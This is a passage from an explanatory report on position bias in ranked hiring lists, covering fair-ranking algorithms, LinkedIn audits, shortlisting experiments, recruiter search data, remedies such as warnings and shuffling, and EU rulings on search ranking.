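The audit is stronger evidence that the lists differed from Det-Greedy's output, because Det-Greedy would have kept each gender within one person of its target. LinkedIn may have changed its system since 2019. The researchers also used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that hides the details of people outside the account holder's extended network, so they may have seen only part of a balanced list. But they found similar patterns in twelve searches with almost no hidden people, so hidden profiles are a less likely explanation.

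A gender imbalance that shrinks further down a list does not show that the ranking adjusts for demographics, because as we count more of any list, each gender's share of the places counted must approach its share of the whole. Behzad and colleagues conclude from such a pattern that LinkedIn probably does adjust. But six of the eight most complete searches returned fewer than 200 people, so the top 100 was most of the list.

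The audit also followed searches over five days. Women in the top 25 on the first day were about seven percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out on a later day. The gap was about four points in the top 50, with no clear difference in the top 75 or 100. The researchers could not tell whether people disappeared because someone had hired them or because LinkedIn had reshuffled the list. If reshuffling was the cause, a list that looks balanced on one day could still give women less exposure over a week.

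Some audits do not measure exposure. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, propose nine measures of bias in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). One is the average change in rank when a CV signals a different sex, age or other characteristic. It treats a fall from rank 1 to rank 3 the same as a fall from 51 to 53, although under the standard formula the first reduces exposure by 50% and the second by 1%.

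### Do employers read lists this way?

The ratio of 1.85 depends on a formula from discounted cumulative gain, a measure of search quality, and not on observations of employers. Other assumptions about how employers read the list give very different ratios for the same ten candidates.

| How the employer reads | Average exposure, group A | Average exposure, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 0.59 | 0.32 | 1.85 |
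| Attention halves at each place and stops after the fifth | 0.39 | 0 | No limit |
| Reads all ten with equal care | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Biega and colleagues used the second pattern in some of their tests. The third is plausible for an employer with only ten applicants. Under that pattern, the order doesn't affect exposure, though it could still affect judgment through trust bias.

Gollapudi and Panigrahy found that no single curve fits every query, even in web search. The formula also ignores page breaks. Recruiter Lite shows 25 people per page, and the formula gives ranks 25 and 26 almost identical exposure, but a recruiter who never opens the second page will not see the 26th person. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually unusual items attract more attention than their rank predicts.

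Singh and Joachims accept that a measured curve could replace the formula, and Biega and colleagues expect the right weights to differ between platforms. According to Sühr and colleagues, though, researchers had tested these fair-ranking methods only with simulated clicks based on web search, and not on hiring decisions. If the curve is wrong, software designed to give exposure in proportion to merit will fail to do so.

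FA\*IR and Det-Greedy avoid this problem because they do not use a curve. Wherever a recruiter stops reading, the people above that point include the required minimum from each group. This is a weaker guarantee than fair attention, because a recruiter who reads only the first profile in the Det-Greedy example will never see anyone from group B.

### The case for and against reordering by group

Geyik and colleagues argue that the top results should resemble the whole group of qualified people. They consider this standard easy to explain and useful to recruiters who want a diverse shortlist. They also see reordering the results as a safeguard in case the scoring model has learned bias from past data, because such bias can be hard to remove from the model.

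Zehlike and colleagues describe how a seemingly neutral score can reflect earlier unfairness. If black pilots have had fewer opportunities to fly, ranking pilots by flight hours puts them at a disadvantage. The software cannot determine whether a group ranks low because of unfairness. Zehlike and colleagues leave that judgment to whoever sets the target, and they accept that qualifications can differ between groups for legitimate reasons.

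The main argument against reordering is that it puts some people above others with higher scores. In the Det-Greedy example, the candidate who scored 0.79 drops to third place, below someone who scored 0.75. If the scores are accurate, reordering also makes the list less useful to the employer, who is best served by seeing candidates in order of how likely they are to be suitable. The loss is small when scores are close, but it can be large under a rule of equal exposure, which ignores scores. Singh and Joachims calculate that if one group's scores were close to zero, that rule would still put an unsuitable person in roughly every second place.

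Biega and colleagues instead object to group targets because position bias affects individuals whatever their group. Two equally good candidates from the same group can get very different amounts of attention, and a group target does not correct this.

Much of the dispute depends on what the scores measure. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, explains that merit-based methods give people the exposure they "deserve" according to their relevance. If the scores are biased, the judgment of what people deserve is biased too. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that a three-point lead for men could arise because 3% of employers are biased against women. Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention when a platform suspects bias in its ranking but cannot confidently correct it.

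LinkedIn's more recent work puts more weight on accurate scores. Behzad and colleagues write that the company's policy of "equal AI treatment" includes checks for predictive parity, which means that a given score predicts the same chance of success in every group. The company also explores remedies that do not use demographic information. The original list of ten could pass a predictive parity check and still give group A 85% more exposure. Singh and Joachims would question that list, but someone who thinks fairness requires only accurate scores would leave it alone.

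People involved in hiring may also care about groups that a system does not cover. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) surveyed 246 job seekers through a Danish recruitment agency, and 30% said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment. This group suspected age far more often than any other cause, whereas LinkedIn's 2019 system balanced only gender. Balancing two genders across two age bands would create four groups, and Geyik and colleagues proved that Det-Greedy can fail to meet its minimum shares when there are four or more groups. They also designed an algorithm that always meets those minimums, but it produced less useful rankings in simulations.

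## Do recruiters follow the order of a candidate list?

Fair-ranking methods rely on the assumption that employers will choose more candidates from a group if software moves that group up a list. Researchers have tested this by showing people the same candidates in different orders, though mostly with paid online participants rather than recruiters. Hiring platforms have records of real recruiters' behaviour, but researchers can learn more from them about how far recruiters read than about how rank affects whom they choose.

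### A shortlisting experiment

Fabris and colleagues recruited 142 people in Europe through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person shortlisted candidates for ten jobs, from warehouse specialist to paediatric nurse. Each list had 10 or 20 invented candidates, and people had to choose one or three. Some people saw every candidate's full profile, while others saw a summary and had to click to see earlier jobs and degrees. Half the participants read that an AI had selected the candidates from 100 applicants.

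The researchers report more than 10,000 shortlisting outcomes. But 142 people with ten lists each could produce at most 1,420 shortlists, so each outcome must be a decision to choose or pass over one candidate. Many of these decisions were made by the same person reading the same list, so together they provide less information than the same number of independent decisions would.

The table shows how often people chose candidates from the bottom half of a list.

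| Comparison | Chosen from the bottom half | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar candidates, or candidates of varied quality | 31% or 18% | Very unlikely |
| Full profiles, or details behind a click | 27% or 22% | Very unlikely |
| 10 candidates, or 20 | 26% or 23% | Possibly (p = 0.06) |
| Three to choose, or one | 26% or 23% | Possibly (p = 0.07) |
| No mention of AI, or an AI selected the candidates | 25% or 24% | Yes (p = 0.4) |

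These lists tended to place fitter candidates higher, so 50% is not a neutral benchmark. For the skilled jobs, only eight candidates in each set of twenty were strong, and ranking by fitness should put all eight in the top half. The drop from 31% to 18% may therefore reflect good judgment rather than stronger position bias.

The 31% is more informative because, for jobs such as driver and warehouse specialist, the researchers had designed all twenty candidates to be about equally suitable. Participants had little reason to favour the top half on merit, yet about 69% of their choices came from it. Some real differences between candidates may have remained, since the order came from ratings by other online workers, who could have noticed the same differences as the participants.

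The comparison of full and hidden profiles is cleaner, since the candidates were the same in both conditions. People chose from the bottom half more often when they saw full profiles, although Fabris and colleagues had expected them to do so less often because longer profiles mean more scrolling. Clicking seems to have put people off more than scrolling.

People also chose from the bottom half slightly more often when they had to pick three candidates instead of one. Someone who needs several people has to consider more of the list, and a candidate at rank 5 can be picked without beating everyone above. But part of the difference would appear without any position bias, because the three best people in a perfectly ordered list are further down on average than the single best.

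Mentioning AI made no detectable difference, but this was a weak test of trust bias. Those who saw the message read that an AI had selected the candidates, but not that it had ordered them. People who read nothing about AI may also have assumed that software had sorted the list. Fabris and colleagues later interviewed twelve recruiters who had also seen no mention of AI, and most assumed that the order reflected years of experience or the number of matching skills.

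### The same candidates in opposite orders

The experiment also showed the same candidates in two opposite orders, which is a better way to measure the effect of rank. Half of the candidates for each job had European names, and half had names common in countries such as Nigeria, India and Turkey. The researchers designed the two groups to be equally qualified. In one order, each place had an 80% chance of going to a candidate with a European name, until one group ran out. In the opposite order, the chance was 20%. Within each group, candidates who fit the job better came first.

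When Europeans dominated the top of the list, non-European candidates were 22% less likely than Europeans to make the shortlist. When non-Europeans dominated the top, they were only 1% less likely. The candidates were the same in both cases, so the order must have caused most or all of this change. When the list was in order of fitness, non-Europeans were 12% less likely to be shortlisted.

Fabris and colleagues then split the combinations of jobs and test conditions in half by how near the top of the list people had made their choices. The table shows how much less likely non-Europeans were to be shortlisted in each half.

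| | Europeans mostly first | Non-Europeans mostly first |
|---|---|---|
| High position bias | 41% | 2% |
| Low position bias | 4% | 0% |

In the high-bias half, Europeans filled about 67% of shortlist places when they dominated the top of the list, and 50% when they did not. In the low-bias half, the order made no detectable difference.

The paper seems to describe this split incorrectly. The researchers measured where people chose on a scale from 0 for the top of the list to 1 for the bottom. According to the text, large values count as "high position bias", but a large value means that people chose from further down. Probably only the wording is wrong and the labels are correct. Reversing the list made a big difference in the half labelled "high" and almost none in the half labelled "low", as we would expect if people chose from nearer the top in the "high" half.

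Even with the right labels, the split does not prove that position bias caused the larger gap, because the researchers did not assign jobs to the two halves at random. People chose nearer the top when candidates varied in quality, so the high-bias half probably contains more of the skilled jobs. Participants may have cared more about where a paediatric nurse had trained than where a warehouse worker had. The effect of reversing the order within each half doesn't have this problem.

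### Why the top place helped some candidates more

The two orders gave their favoured groups about equal exposure, according to the kind of formula fair-ranking researchers use. If exposure alone decided who made the shortlist, non-Europeans would have led by about 41% when they were mostly first, but they were only level with Europeans.

One possible reason is that people already preferred the European candidates. Suppose this preference reduces non-Europeans' chances by about 20%, and a favourable order raises a group's chances by about 20%. The two effects then add up to about 40% when Europeans are listed first, and cancel out when non-Europeans are. The order based on fitness gave neither group much of an advantage in exposure, and it produced a gap of 19% in the high-bias half, which fits this rough calculation.

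Fabris and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, attention discrimination, in which recruiters look closely only at candidates who seem promising at a glance. A foreign background and a low rank both make a candidate seem less promising, so recruiters may never look closely at someone with both. This could explain why the gap nearly disappeared in the conditions where people explored more of the list. The published results show whom people chose but not what they read, so they can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

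The disadvantage fell mainly on candidates who seemed to have moved to Europe recently. They had a 12% chance of making a shortlist, compared with 18% for non-Europeans who had spent their careers in Europe and 17% for Europeans. So a foreign name alone did not seem to matter. The recent migrants' profiles also listed foreign employers and universities, and described their work in less common terms, such as "line operator" instead of "factory operative".

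The wording of recent migrants' profiles probably hurt them twice, because an unfamiliar job title could both lower their starting position in the list and put off the person reading it. Before the experiment, other online workers had rated the profiles without seeing the names of people or organisations, and these ratings determined the order based on fitness. The workers gave recent migrants an average of 3.04 out of 5 and the other non-Europeans 3.28, although the researchers had designed the two groups to be equally fit.

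### Do people choose more women when the order changes?

Sühr and colleagues tested whether fair-ranking algorithms such as Det-Greedy affect hiring decisions. They used profiles from TaskRabbit and, like Fabris and colleagues, recruited people online to act as employers. They found that a fairer order can lead people to choose more women, but how well it works depends on the job and the candidates' profiles.

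Reordering a candidate list can help people whom employers overlook, but it does little for people whom employers read about and reject. Suppose a well-qualified woman moves from rank 7 to rank 2. If the employer reads only the first three profiles and has no preference between men and women, the move gives her a real chance. If the employer reads all ten profiles and wants a man, it achieves nothing. Reordering also does little when the women in a list have fewer reviews or less experience than the men and employers care about that.

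In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied preferences for one gender. More than 4,900 Americans each saw eight candidates for a job, in random order so that rank could not favour either gender, and picked the four they would recommend to a friend. The researchers also assigned names and pronouns at random, so the same surgeon's biography might belong to Robert Brown in one list and Mary Brown in another. Women made up a quarter, half or three-quarters of each list.

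Peng and colleagues found that, for some jobs, a balanced list was enough to correct the gender imbalance in whom people recommended. For nannies and obstetrician-gynaecologists, even a list in which one gender heavily outnumbered the other did not fully correct it. If changing the number of men and women does not remove a preference, changing their order is unlikely to do so.

### What do working recruiters do?

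The volunteers in these experiments did not have to work with the people they chose, and many had probably never hired anyone. Fabris and colleagues therefore watched twelve people with recruiting experience do a shorter version of the task while thinking aloud. Some had taken part in only a few recruitment processes, and one in more than a thousand.

Most of the recruiters read from the top down, and two moved in both directions. When some found a strong candidate, they ticked that person's box or memorised a few details, then compared later candidates with that person. This gives an early strong candidate some advantage, since a later one has to be better to take their place. But the recruiters were willing to replace their favourite, so they did not simply stop at the first acceptable person.

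Four of the recruiters said that a candidate's rank would not affect them. One said that they could not reject anyone "just because somebody is at the top or at the bottom". Considering every candidate is easy when there are ten, as in these sessions, but harder with the 200 or more applications that a corporate job advertisement often attracts. Five recruiters thought that people in their profession would look more closely at the top of a list because they are short of time. They said this after the researchers showed them two deliberately unbalanced lists and asked about the likely effects, so their answers are better evidence of what recruiters expect than of what they do.

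*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) shows how far recruiters read in practice, using records of 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, the system gave the recruiter a list of 100 recommended people, and the recruiter could also search a database of more than 180,000 CVs.

| Per job | Average | Median |
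|---|---|---|
| CVs viewed | 105.7 | 84 |
| CVs clicked | 23.7 | 16 |
| People contacted | 22.95 | 21 |

This is far more than the handful of results most people look at in a web search. However, "viewed" means only that the recruiter saw a candidate's snippet in a list. The median number of people contacted is higher than the median number of CVs clicked, because recruiters could contact someone after seeing only the snippet. Jobindex tells its recruiters to contact 15 to 25 relevant people for each job, so they have to read far down the list. A manager who needs one new employee might stop much sooner.

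Recruiters skipped the recommended list for 37% of the jobs. When they did use it, they do not seem to have just worked down from the top. Women in the database were 71% as likely as men to be among the top recommendations, meaning, for example, the first ten names if the recruiter contacted ten people. But they were 79% as likely as men to be contacted from the list. If recruiters had just taken the first names, the two figures would be about the same. The difference indicates that recruiters used their own judgment, but it does not show how much a person's rank affected their chance of being contacted.

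*From Queries to Candidates* (2025) also shows that recruiters are persistent, based on nearly 18,000 of their search tasks at a large Scandinavian job portal. They usually typed several queries for one job, in sessions that could last for hours, and spent more time on each query as the session went on. A candidate at rank 60 for one query may therefore be at rank 5 for the next. A curve of how attention falls within a single list would underestimate that candidate's chances of being seen.

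### Clicks from an Australian job site

Spina, Maistro and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding User Behavior in Job and Talent Search*, compared recruiters with web searchers more directly. They used about 1.2 million searches by employers on SEEK, a job site in Australia and New Zealand, from the first four months of 2016. The web data were clicks from the Russian search engine Yandex.

Employers also clicked most often near the top, but their clicks fell more slowly with rank than those of web searchers. In web search, clicks usually drop sharply between the last result on one page and the first on the next, but employers' clicks did not. Employers also went further down their lists than job seekers on the same site.

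SEEK did not randomise the order, so the slower fall has at least two possible causes. Employers may be more willing to read on, since missing a good candidate can have serious consequences. Or SEEK's ranking may have been less accurate than Yandex's, which would leave more good candidates further down. In that case, clicks would fall more slowly even if employers and web searchers had the same position bias. SEEK also showed 20 results on each page, compared with Yandex's 10.

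In the SEEK data, the last candidate on each page got slightly more clicks than the one before, a pattern also found in the emails that list new economics papers. An employer who has scrolled to the end of a page may pause there before deciding whether to open another.

### What recruiters say about their own habits

Russell-Rose and Chamberlain surveyed recruiters about how they search. *Searching for talent*, BCS IRSG's summary of the results, reports that the median recruiter examined 30 results per query. When asked how they chose what to open, 56% said they started with the result that looked most relevant, and 28% said they clicked the first one. The researchers take the 28% as a sign of some trust in the search engine's ranking, though starting at the top could also be habit.

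The survey answers probably make recruiters look more thorough than they are. The median recruiter claimed to spend five minutes judging each result, which would take two and a half hours for a query with 30 results. An earlier eye-tracking study put the time as low as seven seconds. The researchers accept that recruiters may have wanted to appear thorough, but note that the eye tracker may have missed repeated looks at the same CV.

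Recruiters on LinkedIn also seem to be careful. A study reported by HR Dive, a trade publication, found that they usually double-check the ranked results of their searches rather than trusting them blindly. NYU Tandon, the engineering school where the study's lead researcher, Mona Sloane, worked, adds that recruiters would benefit from knowing how LinkedIn generates its results. But careful checking doesn't remove position bias if recruiters never reach the lower results. More than 5.7 million people use LinkedIn's recruiting tools, according to company figures cited by Behzad and colleagues, so even a modest effect of rank could matter to many candidates.

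The field evidence suggests that formulas based on web search probably don't describe recruiters well. Recruiters read much further down the list than web users do, search repeatedly, and often don't follow the order they see. But none of these records come from lists in which candidates were randomly reordered, so they can't replace the experiments as a measure of the effect of a higher rank.

### When nobody has ranked the applicants

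Many employers read applications in an order unrelated to merit. Alvarez and colleagues studied hiring at a large European company, where staff chose how to sort the applicants, for instance by surname. Some read every application, while others stopped once they had found enough people who met the basic requirements. They aimed to spend a minute on each application.

When an employer stops reading early, the order of applications matters even if they judge each one perfectly. Suppose that 30 of 120 applicants are suitable, the order is random, and the employer wants six of them. An employer who takes the first six suitable people will finish after about 23 applications, on average. The other 24 suitable applicants miss out because of where they were in the list. An alphabetical list would put the same surnames at a disadvantage every time.

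Alvarez and colleagues simulated recruiters who stopped early and recruiters who read everything, with 120 applicants and six places. When the order was random, those who stopped early produced worse shortlists, especially if the minimum standard was low. When better applicants tended to be higher in the list, the early stoppers did nearly as well as those who read everything, even if the correlation between rank and quality was only moderate (0.5, where 1 is perfect). An employer who stops early therefore depends heavily on how the list was ordered.

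They also simulated screeners who get tired. In one version, the screener's scores drop by 0.005 with each application, on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant who deserves 0.80 would get about 0.78 in fifth place and about 0.40 in eightieth. In another version, tiredness makes the scores more erratic but not lower on average. When outstanding applicants were rare, tired screeners who read every application sometimes chose worse people than tired screeners who stopped after finding six good enough applicants, because the last applications got unreliable scores.

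A quota for a disadvantaged group does not solve this problem. If the order is unrelated to group membership, tiredness affects both groups equally on average, and the screener can meet the quota and still treat two identical applicants differently. The size of the effect in these simulations comes from the researchers' assumptions, so it does not estimate how much tiredness affects real screeners.

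### Does reading order change people's scores?

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, tested the effect of order on reviewers who had to score every answer they were given. About 150 reviewers rated answers that 80 real applicants had given to four work-related questions. Each reviewer rated 100 anonymous answers from 1 to 5, in random order and one question at a time.

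The average rating was 3.35, but answers that came first in a batch averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.17 equals the gap between the top-ranked applicant and the one ranked 12th, or between the 12th, who was on the borderline for an interview, and the 29th. An applicant would gain that much overall only if their answers came first for every reviewer and every question, which could happen if all the reviewers read the applications in the same order.

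Reviewers had to rate every answer and nobody had ranked the answers, so this advantage is hard to explain by reading less or trusting a ranker. The team thinks reviewers are still working out their standards when they begin. Ratings of the first answers were also further from the average of all reviewers, and on the first question this gap shrank by about 17% from the start of the batch to the end.

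The model of tired screeners assumes the opposite, that errors grow with each application. Both patterns could occur at different stages of the work. Each batch had only about 25 answers, so reviewers may have been warming up, while someone who reads 120 full applications may improve at first and then tire.

An answer's score also depended on the answer before it. Average answers got lower scores after an excellent one and higher scores after a poor one, and a poor answer could raise the scores of the next three. Alvarez and colleagues describe a similar result at a college, where the same applicant did better after weaker applicants than after stronger ones. In a list that runs from best to worst, this effect would disadvantage almost everyone below the top candidate, because each follows someone slightly better. But the effect might be small, because neighbours in a ranked list are usually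 close in quality.

The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about hiring. The reviewers came from an online research platform, and the article gives no margin of error for the advantage of being first. The team also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was testing the design of Applied, a hiring platform it had created.

### Real jobs in Ecuador

An experiment with teachers in Ecuador suggests that order can affect even decisions that are important to people, although it concerns people choosing jobs, not employers choosing people. In *Order Effects and Employment Decisions*, Ajzenman, Elacqua and colleagues studied a national website where teachers apply for vacancies. Some teachers saw the vacancies in alphabetical order. Others first saw the schools that had trouble attracting staff, often in poorer areas. Both versions marked these schools with an icon and gave the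 same information about them.

Teachers who saw the hard-to-staff schools first were more likely to apply to one, to make it their first choice, and to get a job there. Ajzenman and colleagues found that the effect did not come from inattentive or less qualified teachers. They think that too many options and fatigue played a part. Teachers might also have taken the new order as a hint from the government about where to apply.

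The Ecuadorian result makes it harder to dismiss the experiments with volunteers on the grounds that nothing was at stake. But we cannot infer from it how large the effect would be for recruiters, who make such choices every week and can go back to the list if the first person they choose turns out badly.

### Language models as screeners

Some employers now use language models to read applications, and these models can also be sensitive to order. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* describes earlier experiments in which a model was more likely to recommend a suitable item when it appeared early in the input than when it appeared at the end. Models can also make less use of documents in the middle of a long input, or choose an option because of its label, such as "A", regardless of its content. Explanations of human position bias, such as trust in the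 ranking or fatigue, may not apply to models. But if a model ranks applicants higher because it read them first, a recruiter who favours the top of the list will give the same people a second advantage.

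## What weakens the pull of the top places, and what does the law require?

Fair-ranking algorithms reorder a list before anyone reads it. Other remedies keep the scores unchanged and try to change how people read, for example by warning them that the order is biased or by showing that two neighbouring candidates are almost equal. Some of these remedies spread the advantage of the top place among more people without reducing it.

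### Warning people that the order is biased

Epstein and colleagues tested two kinds of warning in their 2017 experiments, which followed the design of the original voter experiments. The candidates were David Cameron and Ed Miliband, competing to be British prime minister in 2015. A third of the 3,600 participants saw no warning. Another third saw a warning banner at the top of the page that named the candidate the results favoured. The rest saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate the linked page favoured.

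| Display | Increase in the favoured candidate's supporters | Approximate net change in support | Mentioned the bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 39.0% | 20 points | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 11 points | 21.5% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 7 points | 23.4% |

The net change is about half the increase in supporters. One group saw results that favoured Cameron and an equally large group saw results that favoured Miliband, so about half of these people must have initially supported the candidate their results favoured.

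The banner made no detectable difference to which results people clicked or how long they spent on each page. People who saw the warning probably read much the same things as those who didn't, but gave them less weight. Some may also have changed their answers because the researchers had just pointed out the bias. The labels, however, showed that the 16th result was the first to favour the other candidate, and people clicked on it more often and spent longer reading it.

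Among people who saw no warning, those who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not (67.9% against 36.8%). The 2015 data had suggested the same pattern, and here the difference is too large to attribute to chance. But people who notice a bias may differ from others in many ways, so noticing it may not have caused the larger shift. The gap disappeared among people who saw either warning.

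The effect went away completely only when the results alternated between the two candidates. This is partly true by definition, because an alternating list has no favoured candidate. Alternating also works better for elections than for questions with a known answer. If a search engine alternated between pages for and against a useless cancer treatment, it would put bad advice in first or second place every time.

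Labels take work to produce because every page has to be judged. Four people rated the pages in advance for this experiment, but a working search engine would need software to do it. Epstein and colleagues cite research in which even trained people identified biased language with less than 60% accuracy.

A vague warning may achieve very little. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment on vaccination in which a general warning that people might come across misleading information had little or no effect on their knowledge or attitudes unless it came with clear facts.

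### Labelling results or hiding them

Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, tested a stronger measure. They analysed data from 328 people with strong opinions on a topic such as school uniforms. Each person saw twelve results, half on each side. For some people, the software hid the four results that agreed most strongly with their opinion. They could see a hidden result only by clicking a button confirming that they understood the risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that supports one's existing beliefs.

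Results that agreed with people's opinions got 58% of clicks when the software hid nothing, 34% when it hid the strongest of them, and 54% when it hid four results at random. In both versions that hid results, the hidden ones made up a third of the list but got only about 10% of the clicks, even though the warning was often wrong in the random version.

This experiment shows how strongly one extra click can influence people, but it does not measure whether hiding results weakens position bias, because the order of the results was random. Recruiters' tools also often hide details behind a click. Online participants who shortlisted candidates stayed nearer the top of the list when they had to click to see full profiles.

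People may have avoided the hidden results because they had read the warning or because clicking was a nuisance. *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment, which tested these explanations with 307 people, some of whom saw the warnings on visible results. These labels reduced clicks on results that agreed with people's opinions, but not on results the software had labelled at random. Hiding results reduced clicks in both cases.

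So people seem to have read the visible labels and judged whether each one applied. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people, and prefer measures that help people make their own choices. The same concern applies to ranked lists, because a company that can hide results to correct a bias can also use that power against competitors.

### Showing how uncertain the ranks are

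A numbered list makes the tenth candidate look clearly better than the eleventh, even if the software's scores barely distinguish them. In *Humble AI in the real-world*, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that shows recruiters how uncertain the ranking is. They tested it with real job descriptions and anonymised candidates from a large hiring platform, and assumed a pool of 1,000 candidates for each job.

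The software works in three steps:

1. It hides random parts of a candidate's profile and scores the rest. Repeating this many times gives a range of scores for each person.
2. It draws one score at random from each person's range, sorts everyone by these scores, and repeats the process many times.
3. It counts how often each person lands at each rank.

A candidate who comes third in half of the draws and fifteenth in the other half has an expected rank of 9, although they never come ninth. The prototype lists people by expected rank and puts those with the most uncertain ranks in a second table. Recruiters can choose how many of the uncertain candidates to see, or switch back to the ordinary list.

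Nair and colleagues found that the possible ranks of most candidates overlapped so much that the software could not distinguish them. Sorting candidates by expected rank also produced a very different list from sorting them by original score. We calculated from the similarity scores they report for 16 jobs that the two top-50 lists shared a median of about 13 names. The lists shared 41 names for a warehouse job and none for a business development job.

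Having no names in common is surprising, because two random selections of 50 people from 1,000 would share two or three on average. Purely random errors would largely average out over many draws and leave the same people near the top, so hiding parts of profiles must have changed the scores more systematically, perhaps by penalising people who depended on one important skill. The lack of overlap is good evidence that the ranking was fragile, but it does not show how often the original order was wrong.

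In a separate simulation, Nair and colleagues added random errors to scores whose correct order they knew. Ranking by expected rank recovered that order better than ranking by a single noisy score. They could not run the same check on real candidates because nobody knows their correct order.

They also showed the prototype to 30 recruiters, human resources staff and policy makers. The group liked the general idea, but one person warned that recruiters might blame the candidates in the second table for the software's uncertainty. The group also pointed out that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews and would probably need training to use the tool. Nobody shortlisted candidates with it, so we do not know whether it changes whom recruiters choose. People may also still favour the top of each table, because both are lists.

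### What does it cost to shuffle near-ties?

If the software cannot tell several candidates apart, it could show them in random order. Suppose five candidates have the scores below, where each score is the probability that the person would do the job well. Suppose also that an employer chooses one purely by their place in the list.

| Candidate | Score | Chance of being chosen, in order of score | Chance of being chosen, in random order |
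|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 50% | 20% |
| B | 0.79 | 20% | 20% |
| C | 0.78 | 15% | 20% |
| D | 0.77 | 10% | 20% |
| E | 0.76 | 5% | 20% |

To find the expected quality of the person chosen, we multiply each score by the chance of choosing that candidate and add up the results. In order of score, this gives 0.79:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.79 + 0.15 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.77 + 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.79

In random order, the chance of a good choice is the average score, 0.78. With shuffling, the employer therefore makes about one fewer good choice in every hundred, and E's chance of getting the job rises from 5% to 20%.

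Shuffling reduces expected quality less if the scores are unreliable. If only half of each difference in score reflects a real difference in quality, the expected loss falls to 0.005. The loss is much larger when candidates are further apart. With scores of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, shuffling would reduce the expected quality from 0.70 to 0.60, or ten fewer good choices in every hundred.

It can be hard to decide where a group of near-ties ends. If a sixth candidate scores 0.75, they are as close to E as E is to D, but leaving them out of the shuffle puts them in sixth place every time. The software could avoid a sharp cut-off by adding a small random amount to every score before sorting. Candidates would then change places often only if their scores were close. The random draws in the Humble AI prototype could serve the same purpose if recruiters saw one draw instead of the average.

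Shuffling a list shares out the benefit of position bias but does not remove the bias. In the shopping game, players who knew that the order was random still clicked more often near the top. If software shuffles the list once and shows every recruiter the same order, the candidate who lands first gets the full advantage each time. A new shuffle for each recruiter spreads that advantage more evenly.

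An employer could also choose whom to interview by lottery. This removes position bias from that decision, because nobody chooses from a list. Some research funders use lotteries too. The Health Research Council of New Zealand, for example, has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery among proposals that meet its criteria. But a lottery also discards anything a recruiter could have learned by reading the applications. It makes most sense when reading them would not help much, or when there are too many to read.

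### Which remedies have recruiters tried?

Most of the evidence comes from paid participants in online studies. Epstein and colleagues recruited theirs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and Rieger and colleagues used Prolific for their first experiment. The Humble AI researchers asked professionals for their opinions but did not measure their choices.

LinkedIn's reordering by gender is the main exception, because the company tested it on recruiters doing their normal work, though it did not report who got a job. A warning that halves an effect among online volunteers may not do the same for a recruiter who sees it fifty times a day and might soon stop noticing it.

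### What the law covers

Few laws deal directly with how people read a ranked list. The table shows how five laws and decisions affect the order people see.

| Law or decision | Effect on the order people see |
|---|---|
| Google Shopping decision | Google must position rival shopping services by the same methods as its own |
| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | The largest platforms must not rank their own services more favourably |
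| EU Regulation 2019/1150 | None directly; companies must explain the main factors behind the order |
| EU AI Act | None directly; it regulates hiring software and the people who oversee it |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | None directly; it requires an audit of scores or selection rates |

### Google Shopping and the Digital Markets Act

The 2017 case against Google was about Google placing its own shopping service at or near the top of the results while its algorithms pushed rival services down. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four. The European Commission found that traffic to certain rival websites suddenly fell by 85% in Britain, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France, and said other factors could not explain the drops.

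The Commission based its decision partly on experiments and on data from about 1.7 billion searches. A result lost about half its clicks when it moved from first to third place. The Commission did not need to establish why, because a rival loses the same customers whatever the reason.

Glick and Seabright, writing about competition investigations into search engines, found that rank affected clicks partly because people have limited attention, but mainly because they relied on the search engine's reputation instead of judging each website's. The two causes are hard to separate using click rates, so their relative importance is uncertain.

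Google had to use the same methods to position and display rival shopping services as it used for its own. In 2021 the General Court confirmed the Commission's decision that Google had abused its dominance by favouring its own service. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which dismissed Google's appeal in 2024, notes that the General Court annulled only the finding that the conduct had also harmed competition in general search.

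Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act makes a similar principle a general rule for "gatekeepers", the large platforms the Commission has designated. They must not rank their own services and products more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and their ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. Regulators therefore do not have to prove an abuse of dominance each time.

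The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google Search had broken this rule. The decision of 23 July covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, puts the fine at €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It was part of €890 million in fines that day, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026).

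The decision does not cover AI Overviews, Rijo reports, even though these summaries now take clicks from the links below them. The rule changes only who may benefit from the top place, so even if Google treats every hotel website equally, the first one will still get far more clicks than the fifth. Because the rule concerns a platform's own products, it also does not help a job candidate whom a recruiting website has put on page three.

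### Explaining how a ranking works

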